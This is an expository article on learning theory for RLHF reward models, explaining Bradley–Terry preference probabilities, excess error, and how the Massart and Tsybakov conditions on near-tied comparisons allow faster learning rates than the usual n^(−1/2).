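# Near-ties in human preference data and how fast reward models can learn

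## What does it mean for a reward model to learn at a slow or a fast rate?

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to track how good people would find that response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the chatbot towards higher scores.

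A reward model learns from comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip they preferred. In some of their tasks, people found this easier than giving a clip an absolute score. Chatbot developers ask people the same question about two responses to one prompt. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes newer recipes that add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but reward models still cover the qualities that are hard to write down as rules.

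### From comparisons to scores

MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, each judged by four annotators. One of its prompts asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. The first response goes through a numbered list of things to consider in 356 words. The second essentially says, in 53 words, that it depends on the person's taste. Annotators disagreed about this pair, and *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classifies the disagreement as one over length. Neither response is a mistake, since some people want the checklist and others want the short answer.

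A pair's preference probability, written η, is the chance that an annotator drawn at random from the whole pool prefers the first response. This definition assumes nothing about why people choose as they do. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define the same quantity from the comparisons alone, as the fraction of comparisons between two responses that the first one wins. Four votes are far too few to estimate η precisely, so suppose for illustration that it is 0.6.

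A pair is a near-tie if η is close to 1/2 and an exact tie if η is exactly 1/2. Both terms describe the pair, whereas a tie label is one annotator's explicit answer that the two responses are about equal. A pair can have η = 1/2 without any tie labels if half the annotators firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other.

To get from preferences to scores, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each response has a true reward r, and the preference probability depends only on the reward gap Δ = r₁ − r₂:

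η = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

A gap of 0 gives η = 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The necklace pair, at η = 0.6, has a gap of about 0.41. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves η unchanged, so only the differences between rewards matter. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Under plain Bradley–Terry, η approaches 1 as the gap grows, but people make mistakes even on easy comparisons, so Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to assume that 10% of answers were random.

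Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible under this formula. For each comparison, the penalty is −log of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model gives the long necklace answer a probability of 0.6, the penalty is 0.51 when the annotator picks that answer and 0.92 when the annotator picks the short one.

A large difference from chess is that a response in reward-model data is typically compared only once, with one other response. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models took part in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each. Because a pair in reward-model data typically has only one vote, the model cannot learn the pair's η by counting votes and has to use features of the text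 to generalise from other pairs.

### Best attainable accuracy and excess error

A reward model predicts that the response with the higher score will win. To test it, a developer counts how many labels it predicts correctly among those it has not seen. This accuracy cannot reach 100%, because annotators disagree. On the necklace pair, the best possible prediction is the long response, which is wrong whenever the annotator is one of the 40% who prefer the other response.

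The ceiling on accuracy is the average of max(η, 1−η) over all pairs, because someone who knows η for every pair and always names the likelier winner is right with that probability on each pair. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis prove in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* that, for ordering problems in general, no rule makes fewer errors than the one that picks the likelier winner. The ceiling can be low. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model went against the order of the true rewards, so even someone who knew those rewards exactly would have matched only 66.4% of the labels.

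It makes little sense, then, to judge a model by its distance from 100%. The useful measure is the excess error, which is the best attainable accuracy minus the model's accuracy on the same distribution of pairs. It follows pair by pair:

- If the model names the likelier winner, it is right with probability max(η, 1−η). That equals the ceiling, and the pair adds nothing to the excess error.
- If the model names the less likely winner, it is right with probability min(η, 1−η). It loses the difference between the two, which is |η − (1−η)| = |2η − 1|.

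Averaging over pairs gives the identity from which Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers*, start:

excess error = average over all pairs of |2η − 1| × (1 if the model orders the pair wrongly, 0 if not)

The average includes all pairs, counting those the model orders correctly as zero, so the excess error equals the share of wrongly ordered pairs multiplied by the mean of |2η − 1| among those pairs.

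Excess error depends on both how many pairs a model misorders and how close those pairs are to ties. Suppose a model misorders 100 of 1,000 pairs. If all 100 have η = 0.9, the excess error is 8 percentage points. At η = 0.6 it is 2 points, and at η = 0.51 it is 0.2. If all 100 are exact ties, it is zero, because either prediction is right half the time.

Pukdee and colleagues instead measure the share of pairs that the learned scores and the true scores put in the same order, so every misordered pair counts equally. On that measure, the first three models above each lose 10 points. Results in one measure do not carry over to the other without further argument, and the two measures differ most on near-ties.

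### Slow and fast rates

Let n be the number of comparisons in the training data. A model learns at the slow rate if its excess error falls in proportion to n^(−1/2), and at a fast rate if the error falls faster than that. Audibert and Tsybakov use "fast" in the same sense.

The exponent −1/2 is familiar from opinion polls, where quadrupling the number of respondents halves the margin of error. It also appears in learning theory. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, consider a learner that chooses from a set of prediction rules that includes the best one. A number V (the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension) measures how rich the set is. In the worst case over all sources of labels, the excess error is of order √(V/n), and no learning method can improve on that order. If the labels contain no noise, the order drops to V/n. *Optimal exponential bounds on the accuracy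 of classification* (2011) states that assumptions about the complexity of the set of rules alone, however strong, never give a rate better than n^(−1/2), whereas a limit on how η behaves near 1/2 allows rates up to n^(−1).

The "slow" rate of n^(−1/2) is a benchmark, and learning can be slower. If we assume only that η varies smoothly with the features of a pair, the guaranteed rate is slower than n^(−1/2), and it gets worse as the number of features grows. A model that cannot represent the right ordering keeps some excess error however much data it is trained on. Learning can also be faster than n^(−1), and Audibert and Tsybakov construct cases where it is.

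To see what the exponents mean in practice, we can start with a model that has an excess error of 4 points at 10,000 comparisons and compare how that error would fall from there at three different rates.

| Comparisons | n^(−1/2) | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 40,000 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 160,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.25 |

Getting down to 1 point takes 160,000 comparisons at the slow rate, 80,000 at n^(−2/3) and 40,000 at n^(−1). Every comparison takes an annotator's time, so a developer would like to know which rate applies.

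The differences between the rates look smaller when measured in accuracy, which is what developers usually report. If the best attainable accuracy is 75%, the model starts at 71% and reaches 73.0%, 73.4% or 74.0% with 40,000 comparisons, depending on the rate. All three curves flatten, so a developer who does not know the best attainable accuracy cannot tell the rate from the flattening alone.

### Cheap to get wrong, hard to get right

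Near-ties have two properties with opposite effects. The first is that mistakes on them add little to the excess error. By the identity for the excess error, a mistake on a pair with η = 0.51 adds one fortieth as much as a mistake on a pair with η = 0.9.

The second is that near-ties take a lot of data to learn. Suppose a developer asks several annotators to judge the same pair and takes the majority vote. At η = 0.6, about 65 votes give a 95% chance that the majority is right. At η = 0.51, the same confidence takes about 6,800 votes, roughly a hundred times as many for a distance from 1/2 that is ten times smaller. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, find the same scaling for learners that must rank a set of items exactly and can choose each comparison based on earlier results. The number of comparisons these learners need grows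 at least as the inverse square of |η − 1/2| between neighbours in the ranking, even when they know that the labels follow Bradley–Terry.

Near-ties are also difficult for a reward model, even though it doesn't hold a separate vote on each pair. Pukdee and colleagues show that a model will order a pair correctly if its error in estimating the reward gap is smaller than the gap itself, so small gaps leave little room for error. They tested this on 16 synthetic items by training a small neural network on labels from one set of true scores, and then on labels from a second set with the same order but even spacing. With few comparisons, the network ordered the evenly spaced items markedly better, especially the pairs that had been closest together in the first set. The advantage shrank with more data. Even the evenly spaced scores were still close, since neighbouring items differed by 0.125,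 which gives η = 0.53 under Bradley–Terry.

Near-ties account for many of a model's mistakes, but each of these mistakes adds little to the excess error. Whether near-ties slow learning therefore depends on how many there are and how far they are from 1/2. If the model can estimate each η to within some error ε after n comparisons, it orders the pairs further than ε from 1/2 correctly. It may get pairs much closer than ε wrong, with almost no effect on the excess error. Most of the excess error comes from pairs at a distance of about ε, which are close enough to 1/2 to get wrong and far enough from it to matter. As the data grow, ε shrinks, and the pairs that contribute most are closer to 1/2. The excess error falls only as fast as ε if the share of pairs within ε of 1/2 stays the same, and faster if that share shrinks too.

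The worst case behind the slow rate involves near-ties, pairs for which η is close to 1/2. Massart and Nédélec observe that a closely related worst-case bound comes from distributions that let η get arbitrarily close to 1/2. The conditions named after Massart and Tsybakov rule out such distributions by limiting how many pairs can have η near 1/2, which makes fast rates possible.

In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) make an assumption of this type for reward models. They assume that people usually clearly prefer the best response to its rivals, and derive a sharper guarantee from this. They also suggest that clear preferences help explain why RLHF needs relatively few comparisons. That explanation requires the assumption to hold for the pairs that annotators actually see, and pairs like the two necklace answers are a reason to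 check whether it does.

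## What do the Massart and Tsybakov conditions say, and why do they speed up learning?

Both conditions restrict how η can vary over the pairs that annotators judge. The Massart condition is the stricter one. It holds if there is a fixed distance h > 0 such that every pair satisfies

|η − 1/2| ≥ h

With h = 0.1, at least 60% of annotators favour the same response in every pair. Massart and Nédélec write the condition as |2η − 1| ≥ h, so their h is twice the h used here.

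The Tsybakov condition allows near-ties but limits how many there can be. It holds with margin exponent α if there is a constant C such that, for every small t,

(share of pairs with 0 < |η − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α

The exponent α determines how quickly near-ties become rarer as the preference probability approaches 1/2. If t becomes ten times smaller, the limit on the share of pairs within t of 1/2 becomes ten times smaller at α = 1 and a hundred times smaller at α = 2. At α = 0 the condition rules nothing out, since no share exceeds 1. A distribution that satisfies the Massart condition satisfies the Tsybakov condition for every α, which is why statisticians call the Massart condition the α = ∞ case.

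Mammen and Tsybakov introduced the first version of the condition in *Smooth discrimination analysis* (1999), which studies how to decide which of two populations an observation belongs to. They limited the size of the region where the two populations are almost equally likely, and found that the error could then fall faster than n^(−1/2). Tsybakov introduced the version in terms of η in *Optimal aggregation of classifiers in statistical learning* (2004).

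Five made-up distributions of η show what the conditions allow.

| How η varies over pairs | Share within 0.1 of 1/2 | Share within 0.01 of 1/2 | Largest α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share within t is 1/log₂(1/t) | 30% | 15% | 0 |
| Peak at 1/2, share within t is √(2t) | 45% | 14% | 1/2 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1, share within t is 2t | 20% | 2% | 1 |
| Dip at 1/2, share within t is 4t² | 4% | 0.04% | 2 |
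| No pair between 0.35 and 0.65 | 0 | 0 | ∞ |

Only the last example satisfies the Massart condition, with h = 0.15. The first fails the Tsybakov condition for every α above zero. Near-ties become rarer as the margin around 1/2 shrinks, but so slowly that 5% of pairs still have preference probabilities within one millionth of 1/2.

Tsybakov also shows how α depends on the way η crosses 1/2. Suppose η depends on one feature x and crosses 1/2 at x = 0, and that pairs are about equally common at all values of x near 0. If η crosses with a non-zero slope, the pairs with η within t of 1/2 have |x| at most a constant multiple of t, so α = 1. If η flattens as it crosses, as x³ does at 0, more pairs have η near 1/2 and α = 1/3. If η jumps from below 1/2 to above it, α is infinite. Under Bradley–Terry, α depends on how common small reward gaps are.

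Both conditions concern arbitrarily small t, so a distribution can formally satisfy them and still contain many near-ties. For example, if 30% of pairs are near-ties with η = 0.51 and the rest have η = 0.9, the distribution satisfies the Massart condition with h = 0.01. For a dataset of realistic size, the value of h or C therefore matters as well as the exponent.

### Why the condition leaves out exact ties

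Tsybakov's 2004 condition limits the share of pairs with |η − 1/2| ≤ t, including exact ties, to at most C·t^α. This limit shrinks to zero as t does, so the share of exact ties must be zero. Audibert and Tsybakov count only pairs with 0 < |η − 1/2| ≤ t, so their version allows any number of exact ties. This works because exact ties add nothing to the excess error.

The difference matters for preference data because some pairs may well be exact ties. If 20% of pairs are exact ties and η is uniform over the rest, the later version holds with α = 1 and the earlier one fails for every positive α. The Massart condition as stated above also rules out exact ties. Audibert and Tsybakov use a version that allows them and requires only that no other pair has |η − 1/2| ≤ t₀, for some fixed t₀.

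### From sampling noise to a fast rate

A simple example shows how having few near-ties speeds up learning. Suppose a developer has a finite list of M prediction rules, including the best rule, which names the likelier winner of every pair. The developer does not know which rule is best, so they pick the one that makes the fewest errors on n comparisons, a method called empirical risk minimisation. For any rule on the list, let d be its excess error and D the share of pairs that it orders wrongly. Assume for now that there are no exact ties.

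We can score a rule against the best rule on each comparison, with +1 if only the first rule is wrong, −1 if only the best rule is wrong, and 0 if they agree. The average score over the n comparisons has expected value d. Its standard deviation is at most √(D/n), because only a share D of the comparisons can have a non-zero score. A bad rule does at least as well as the best one on these comparisons only if chance brings its average score down from d to zero or below, which is unlikely once d is much larger than √(D/n).

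Since D cannot exceed 1, the developer's excess error is at most about n^(−1/2), which is the slow rate. A longer list makes it more likely that a worse rule looks best by chance, which multiplies the bound by roughly √(log M) but leaves the dependence on n unchanged. Clémençon and colleagues note that this kind of bound is often quite loose because it replaces the variance with a constant. The variance is much smaller for a rule that rarely disagrees with the best rule.

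The Tsybakov condition guarantees that good rules rarely disagree with the best rule. Take any distance t and split the wrongly ordered pairs in two:

- Those within t of 1/2 make up at most C·t^α of all pairs, by the condition.
- Those further away each add more than 2t to the excess error, so they make up at most d/(2t) of all pairs.

Adding the two gives

D ≤ C·t^α + d/(2t)

This holds for every t, so we can choose the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. Apart from constants, that is t = d^(1/(1+α)), and the result is

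D ≤ constant × d^(α/(1+α))

Tsybakov proves the same inequality in the form d ≥ c₀·D^κ, where κ = (1+α)/α.

If η is uniform, we can check this directly. Misordering the pairs with η closest to 1/2 adds the least excess error for a given share of misordered pairs. A rule that misorders every pair with η within t of 1/2 misorders a share D = 2t of all pairs and has an excess error of d = 2t². So a rule with an excess error of 2 percentage points misorders at most 20% of pairs, and one with an excess error of 0.02 points misorders at most 2%. Without any condition on η, a rule could have a tiny excess error and still misorder every pair, because all of them might be near-ties.

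A rule with small excess error rarely disagrees with the best rule, which reduces the sampling noise and forces the excess error to be smaller still. Suppose α = 1 and the excess error starts at n^(−1/2). Then D is at most about n^(−1/4), and the noise √(D/n) falls to n^(−5/8). Repeating the step gives n^(−21/32). The exponents 0.5, 0.625 and 0.656 are approaching 2/3.

For general α, the process stops where d equals the noise that it implies:

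d = √(d^(α/(1+α)) / n), which gives d = n^(−(1+α)/(2+α))

The exponent is 1/2 at α = 0, 2/3 at α = 1, and approaches 1 as α grows. Formal proofs use sharper tools to bound the probability of a lucky average, but the exponent comes from this calculation. *Optimal oracle inequality for aggregation of classifiers under low noise condition* (Lecué, 2006) studies a procedure that gives exponential weights to M prediction rules, and obtains an error term of the optimal order, (log M / n)^((1+α)/(2+α)). Massart and Nédélec get the same exponent, up to a logarithmic factor, for infinite sets of rules with a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension V.

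Learning is slower when the set of possible rules is richer. Tsybakov measures richness by a number ρ, which is larger when the boundary between "first wins" and "second wins" can be more irregular. For ρ between 0 and 1, the rate is n^(−(1+α)/(2+α+αρ)), or about n^(−0.57) at α = 1 and ρ = 1/2. This is still faster than n^(−1/2), the rate Tsybakov guarantees for the same learner at every such ρ when near-ties are not limited. The developer does not need to know α to benefit from it, since the learner is the same in both cases.

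Exact ties complicate the argument. Two rules that disagree on an exact tie are equally good there, but one will look better by chance. Suppose that 20% of pairs are exact ties and that two rules make opposite predictions on all of them. With 10,000 comparisons, the ties alone give the difference between the rules' observed error rates a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points. A rule that is truly 0.3 points worse on the other pairs can easily have the lower observed error rate. This noise falls only as n^(−1/2), even if there are no near-ties.

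Audibert and Tsybakov handle exact ties by comparing each rule with a best rule that agrees with it on all of them, so the bound on D still holds. But their proof for empirical risk minimisation then assumes that all these best rules make the same number of errors in the data. That is true only if none of the pairs are exact ties or the rules treat them alike. For a learner that counts errors, then, exact ties don't reduce the final accuracy but can still slow down the search for the right rule.

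### How large the gap has to be

Under the Massart condition, the bound on D is simpler. Every wrongly ordered pair adds at least 2h to the excess error, so D ≤ d/(2h). Putting this into the same calculation, with V in place of log M, gives an excess error of order

V / (2hn)

Massart and Nédélec prove this up to a factor of 1 + log(4h²n/V) when 2h is larger than √(V/n). For smaller h, the gap doesn't improve their guarantee, which stays at the usual √(V/n).

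If V = 1,000 and h = 0.1, the improvement starts only at 25,000 comparisons. If h is instead 0.01, as in the distribution where 30% of pairs have η = 0.51, it starts only at 2.5 million.

The improvement can also be modest at first. With h = 0.1 and a million comparisons, V/(2hn) is 0.5 points and √(V/n) is 3.2 points, ignoring constants, but the logarithmic factor of about 4.7 raises the first figure to 2.3 points. Massart and Nédélec show that this factor can be removed for some sets of rules. It cannot be removed for others, including rules that divide the feature space with a flat boundary, as linear models do.

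Learning can be fast even when the best attainable accuracy is low, because the rate depends more on whether there are pairs with η near 1/2 than on the total amount of disagreement. If every pair has η = 0.75 or η = 0.25, the best attainable accuracy is only 75%, but the excess error still falls as V/n, apart from the logarithmic factor, as it would if annotators always agreed. Massart and Nédélec use this case to compare their result with earlier bounds that depend only on the best attainable accuracy. Those bounds approach V/n only when that accuracy is close to 100%.

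### Estimating η first

A reward model is normally trained to estimate the probability η that the first response in a pair is preferred, rather than to minimize the number of errors directly. It predicts that the first response wins if the estimate, η̂, is at least 1/2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the same as picking the response with the higher score. Statisticians call such a predictor a plug-in rule because it plugs an estimate of η into the formula for the best rule.

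Audibert and Tsybakov showed that plug-in rules can reach fast rates, and sometimes faster rates than empirical risk minimisation reaches. Mammen and Tsybakov had concluded in 1999 that nobody could guarantee fast rates for plug-in rules.

The core of their argument is short. As before, an estimate that is within e of the truth on every pair can name the wrong winner only if |η − 1/2| ≤ e. By the Tsybakov condition, such pairs make up at most C·e^α of the total, leaving out exact ties. Each mistake on one of them costs at most 2e. Multiplying the two gives

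excess error ≤ 2C·e^(1+α)

If η is uniform, then C = 2 and α = 1. An estimate within 0.05 of every η has an excess error of at most 1 percentage point. Reducing the estimation error tenfold, to 0.005, lowers this bound a hundredfold, to 0.01 percentage points.

If a parametric model, which has a fixed number of unknown weights, has the right functional form, its estimation error typically falls as n^(−1/2), so its excess error falls as n^(−(1+α)/2). At α = 1 this rate is n^(−1), which is faster than the n^(−2/3) rate of empirical risk minimisation.

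The estimate does not have to be accurate on every pair at once. Audibert and Tsybakov assume only that, on any given pair, the probability of an error larger than δ falls exponentially in nδ². They sort the pairs into bands, each twice as far from 1/2 as the one before. The limit on the number of pairs in a band and the loss from each mistake grow as powers of the distance from 1/2, but the chance of a mistake shrinks exponentially. The furthest bands therefore add very little to the total loss, and the rate stays n^(−(1+α)/2).

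| α | Limit on the wrongly ordered share D | Rate for a set of rules of finite complexity | Rate for a parametric estimate of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| 1 | of order d^(1/2) | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1) |
| ∞ | of order d | n^(−1) | exponential |

(The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.)

The last two columns differ because they rest on different assumptions. In the third column, we assume only that the right ordering belongs to some limited set. The value of η can jump arbitrarily from one pair to another, so a clear preference on one pair carries no information about how close η is to 1/2 on another. In a parametric model, every value of η depends on the same weights, so comparisons with clear winners help to estimate the weights that determine which way each near-tie goes. Audibert and Tsybakov stress that this choice of assumption matters more than the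 choice between counting errors and estimating η.

The guarantee weakens if the estimate is accurate only on average. For an estimate with mean squared error m, Audibert and Tsybakov bound the excess error by a constant times m^((1+α)/(2+α)). If m falls as 1/n, the bound falls as n^(-(1+α)/(2+α)), or n^(-2/3) at α = 1. A small average error still allows large errors on a small share of pairs, and these might reverse the order of those pairs. For a reward model, it therefore matters whether a theorem controls the error on each pair or only the average error.

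### Smooth preferences in many dimensions

Few people would claim to know the exact functional form of human preferences. A weaker assumption is that η varies smoothly with d features of a pair. (From here on, d is the number of features.) The smoothness is a number β. Roughly, β = 1 means that η has a limited slope, and β = 2 means that the slope itself also changes at a limited rate. Audibert and Tsybakov prove that a plug-in rule then has an excess error of order

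n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d))

This result also requires that pairs are reasonably common throughout the region of features where they occur.

With β = 2, d = 10 and α = 1, the exponent is 4/14, or about 0.29. The ten features make this worse than the slow rate of n^(−1/2), even though near-ties are no more common than when η is uniform. Halving the excess error takes about 11 times as many comparisons, compared with 4 times at the slow rate. The condition on near-ties still helps a great deal, because at α = 0 the exponent would be 0.14 and halving the error would take 128 times as many comparisons.

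The formula gives a fast rate only if αβ is greater than d/2. With β = 2 and d = 10, α would have to exceed 2.5, which is hard to achieve because a smooth function that crosses 1/2 stays close to 1/2 around the crossing. Audibert and Tsybakov prove that, for β of at least 1, α cannot exceed 1 if η crosses 1/2 inside the region where pairs occur. With preference data, swapping the two responses turns η into 1 − η, so η has to pass through 1/2 if the features can change continuously from a pair to its swapped version.

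If some kinds of pairs are very rare, the guarantee gets worse again, because near-ties may then sit in parts of the feature space with few comparisons to learn from. The exponent becomes β(1+α)/((2+α)β+d), which is 0.25 in the example. As η gets smoother, this exponent rises only toward (1+α)/(2+α), the value for a set of rules of finite complexity.

These calculations treat all ten features as independent directions in which η can vary, but real data may vary in fewer. In *Pairwise Ranking with Gaussian Kernels*, Lei and Shi (2023) extend Tsybakov's condition to ranking and find that the rate can improve if the data lie on a lower-dimensional set. The number of features a language model computes is therefore a poor guide to the right value of d.

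### What the lower bounds establish

The rates so far are upper bounds on the excess error, so a better method might improve on them. Lower bounds show that for every learning method and every n, some distribution that satisfies the assumptions leaves an excess error of at least a constant times the stated rate, so no method can improve the worst-case rate by more than a constant factor.

Audibert and Tsybakov construct such distributions by dividing the feature space into many small cells. In each cell, η is slightly above or slightly below 1/2, and the direction in one cell carries no information about the others. With n comparisons, a learner has too few in each cell to tell whether η is above or below 1/2. Because η is smooth, it must stay close to 1/2 when the cells are small, so the Tsybakov condition limits how many pairs these cells can contain. The resulting lower bound matches the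 rate n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) whenever αβ is at most d. Tsybakov proves a matching lower bound for rules with smooth boundaries.

Massart and Nédélec show that, for a set of rules with dimension V, no method can guarantee an excess error below the order of √(V/n) or V/(2hn), whichever is smaller. At a given n, this bound is largest when 2h is about √(V/n). With V = 1,000 and n = 100,000, this gives h = 0.05, so the hardest pairs have η near 0.55 or 0.45.

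The hardest distribution therefore changes with n, so the excess error on one fixed distribution can eventually fall faster than n^(−1/2) despite the lower bound. In the example where every pair has η = 0.51 or 0.9, learning does eventually speed up, though possibly only after more comparisons than any developer will collect. Similarly, the excess error can fall faster than n^(−2/3) when α = 1, as it does for the parametric model.

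A limit on near-ties doesn't guarantee fast learning by itself, because if the right ordering can be arbitrarily complicated, learning can be arbitrarily slow even when annotators never disagree. Steinwart and Scovel (2004), in *When do Support Vector Machines learn fast?*, cite Devroye's theorem that no algorithm has a uniform rate over all distributions. They therefore combine Tsybakov's condition with a second one, on how well their method can approximate the right answer.

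### When a gap gives exponential rates

If no pair has 0 < |η − 1/2| ≤ t₀, an estimate of η within t₀ of the true value adds no excess error. The excess error is therefore at most the probability that the estimate on a random pair is off by more than t₀. Audibert and Tsybakov show that this probability can fall exponentially in n. Their result requires η to have some smoothness, however little, and pairs to be reasonably common throughout the region where they occur.

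This is compatible with Massart and Nédélec's lower bound of order V/n under a gap, because their setting allows rare kinds of pairs that are unrelated to the rest. If a kind of pair makes up only 1/n of the total, a dataset of n comparisons may well contain no example of it, and the learner then has to guess. Audibert and Tsybakov's assumptions rule this out, because every pair has enough similar pairs around it.

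Even with an exponential rate, a learner may need many comparisons before the guarantee becomes useful. In Audibert and Tsybakov's proof, the exponent is proportional to n·t₀^(2+d/β) if the learner averages over the widest neighbourhood the gap allows. With β = 2 and d = 10, the power of t₀ is 7, so halving the gap means the learner needs 128 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

A gap is also hard to reconcile with a smooth η. Audibert and Tsybakov note that a smooth η can have a gap if a corridor with no pairs in it separates the region of feature space where η is above 1/2 from the region where it is below. In preference data, a pair of nearly identical responses would fall inside that corridor, because swapping them hardly changes the pair, so a smooth η must be close to 1/2.

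## How many near-ties does the Bradley–Terry model imply?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair is a near-tie if its reward gap Δ is small but not zero. The number of near-ties therefore depends on how common small gaps are among the pairs that annotators see.

### From preference probabilities to reward gaps

Subtracting 1/2 from the Bradley–Terry formula gives

η − 1/2 = ½·tanh(Δ/2) ≈ Δ/4 for small Δ

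The approximation is good over a wide range. A gap of 0.04 gives η = 0.51, and even at a gap of 1 the approximation gives 0.75 where the exact value is 0.73. So η is within t of 1/2 when |Δ| is below about 4t. (The exact limit is log((1+2t)/(1−2t)).)

Suppose the gaps have a probability density f that is continuous and positive at zero. The gaps between −4t and 4t form an interval of width 8t, over which the density is close to f(0), so

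(share of pairs with |η − 1/2| ≤ t) ≈ 8·f(0)·t

This is the Tsybakov condition with α = 1 and C of about 8·f(0). If the density behaves like |Δ|^k near zero, then α = 1 + k. A density that falls to zero in proportion to |Δ| gives α = 2, and one that grows like |Δ|^(−1/2) as Δ approaches zero gives α = 1/2. The Massart condition requires an interval around zero that contains no gaps. For h = 0.1, every gap must be at least 0.41 in absolute value.

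Luo and colleagues use the same factor of 1/4 to turn their assumption about clear preferences into one about rewards. They write the exponent as α/(1−α), so their α = 1/2 corresponds to α = 1 here. They also cover Thurstone's model, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. The normal curve's slope at zero is 0.40 instead of 0.25, which changes C but not α. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the logistic slope falls to 0.225, which also changes only C.

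A general argument suggests that α = 1. In *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021) study learners that choose actions using recorded data, and apply a similar condition to the gap in value between the best action and the next best. When situations vary continuously, this gap is small only near the boundary where two actions tie. Unless the gap flattens out at the boundary, it grows in proportion to the distance from it, which gives α = 1. Hu and colleagues prove this for values that are linear in features with a bounded density, and offer it as a heuristic for other cases. With only finitely many situations, there is a smallest non-zero gap, so α is infinite. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) gives the same two values for a related problem.

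### Two responses from the same model

In the setup that Sun and colleagues analyse, both responses in a comparison come from the language model that the developer wants to train. Here we can derive α without knowing much about the rewards. Suppose that the rewards of the two responses are independent draws from a density g. The density of the gap is then

f(δ) = ∫ g(u + δ)·g(u) du

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this integral is at most the square root of ∫ g(u + δ)² du times ∫ g(u)² du. Shifting a function sideways does not change its integral, so both factors are equal and

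f(δ) ≤ ∫ g(u)² du = f(0)

The density of the gap is therefore highest at zero, whatever the shape of g. For example, if half of a model's responses are excellent and the other half are terrible, half of all pairs still contain two responses of the same kind, and many of these pairs have small gaps.

Since f(0) is the integral of a square, it cannot be zero, and the Massart condition fails. If f(0) is finite, f is also continuous, and α is exactly 1.

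A counting argument gives the same limit on α without calculus. If all rewards for a prompt lie in a range of length 4, we can divide it into 100 bins of width 0.04. Two independent draws land in the same bin at least 1% of the time, and more often if some bins are likelier than others. Rewards in the same bin differ by at most 0.04, so at least 1% of pairs have η within 0.01 of 1/2. With bins a tenth as wide, at least 0.1% of pairs have η within 0.001 of 1/2. The share of pairs with η within t of 1/2 therefore cannot shrink faster than in proportion to t, so α cannot exceed 1 unless some of these pairs are exact ties.

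Rewards vary more for some prompts than for others. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) approximates the reward scores of a model's responses by a normal distribution with a separate mean and standard deviation σ for each prompt. The mean cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's, so f(0) for the whole dataset is the average of 1/(2σ√π) over prompts. Prompts with small σ, for which the model's answers are all about equally good, can dominate this average. If they are common enough to make it infinite, α can fall below 1. For example, if the share of prompts with σ below s is √s for small s, then α = 1/2.

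### A worked example

Suppose rewards follow a standard normal distribution for every prompt. The gap between two independent rewards is then normal with variance 2, so f(0) = 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.28 and C is about 2.26. For η to be within 0.01 of 1/2, the gap must be within 0.04 of zero, or 0.028 standard deviations, which happens for 2.3% of pairs. The table repeats the calculation for wider margins and for rewards that are half or twice as spread out.

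| Standard deviation of rewards | η within 0.01 of 1/2 | Within 0.05 | Within 0.10 | C | Best attainable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 22.3% | 43.4% | 4.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 11.3% | 22.6% | 2.3 | 72% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 5.7% | 11.4% | 1.1 | 83% |

Within each row, the share of pairs grows almost in proportion to the margin, as α = 1 implies. The row for standard normal rewards is close to the earlier example in which η is uniform from 0 to 1.

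The Bradley–Terry formula fixes the amount of noise in the labels, so halving the spread of the rewards is equivalent to doubling the noise. This doubles C and leaves α at 1. More careful annotators would likewise reduce C without changing α. With rewards ten times as spread out as in the standard example, only 0.2% of pairs would have η within 0.01 of 1/2, but near-ties would still thin out at the same rate closer to 1/2. (All of this assumes that the noise is the same for every pair and every annotator.)

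For comparison, Bradley–Terry noise reversed 33.6% of the labels in the simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Normally distributed rewards would give the same percentage if their standard deviation were about 0.65 on every prompt. About 3.5% of pairs would then have η within 0.01 of 1/2, and 17% within 0.05.

### Pairs chosen in other ways

Developers also compare responses from different models. If one model's rewards are 2 units higher on average and both models' rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the stronger model wins about 82% of comparisons. The density of the gap at zero falls to 37% of its value for equal models, which leaves 0.8% of pairs with η within 0.01 of 1/2. But α is still 1 because the two reward distributions overlap. It would exceed 1 only if they barely overlapped.

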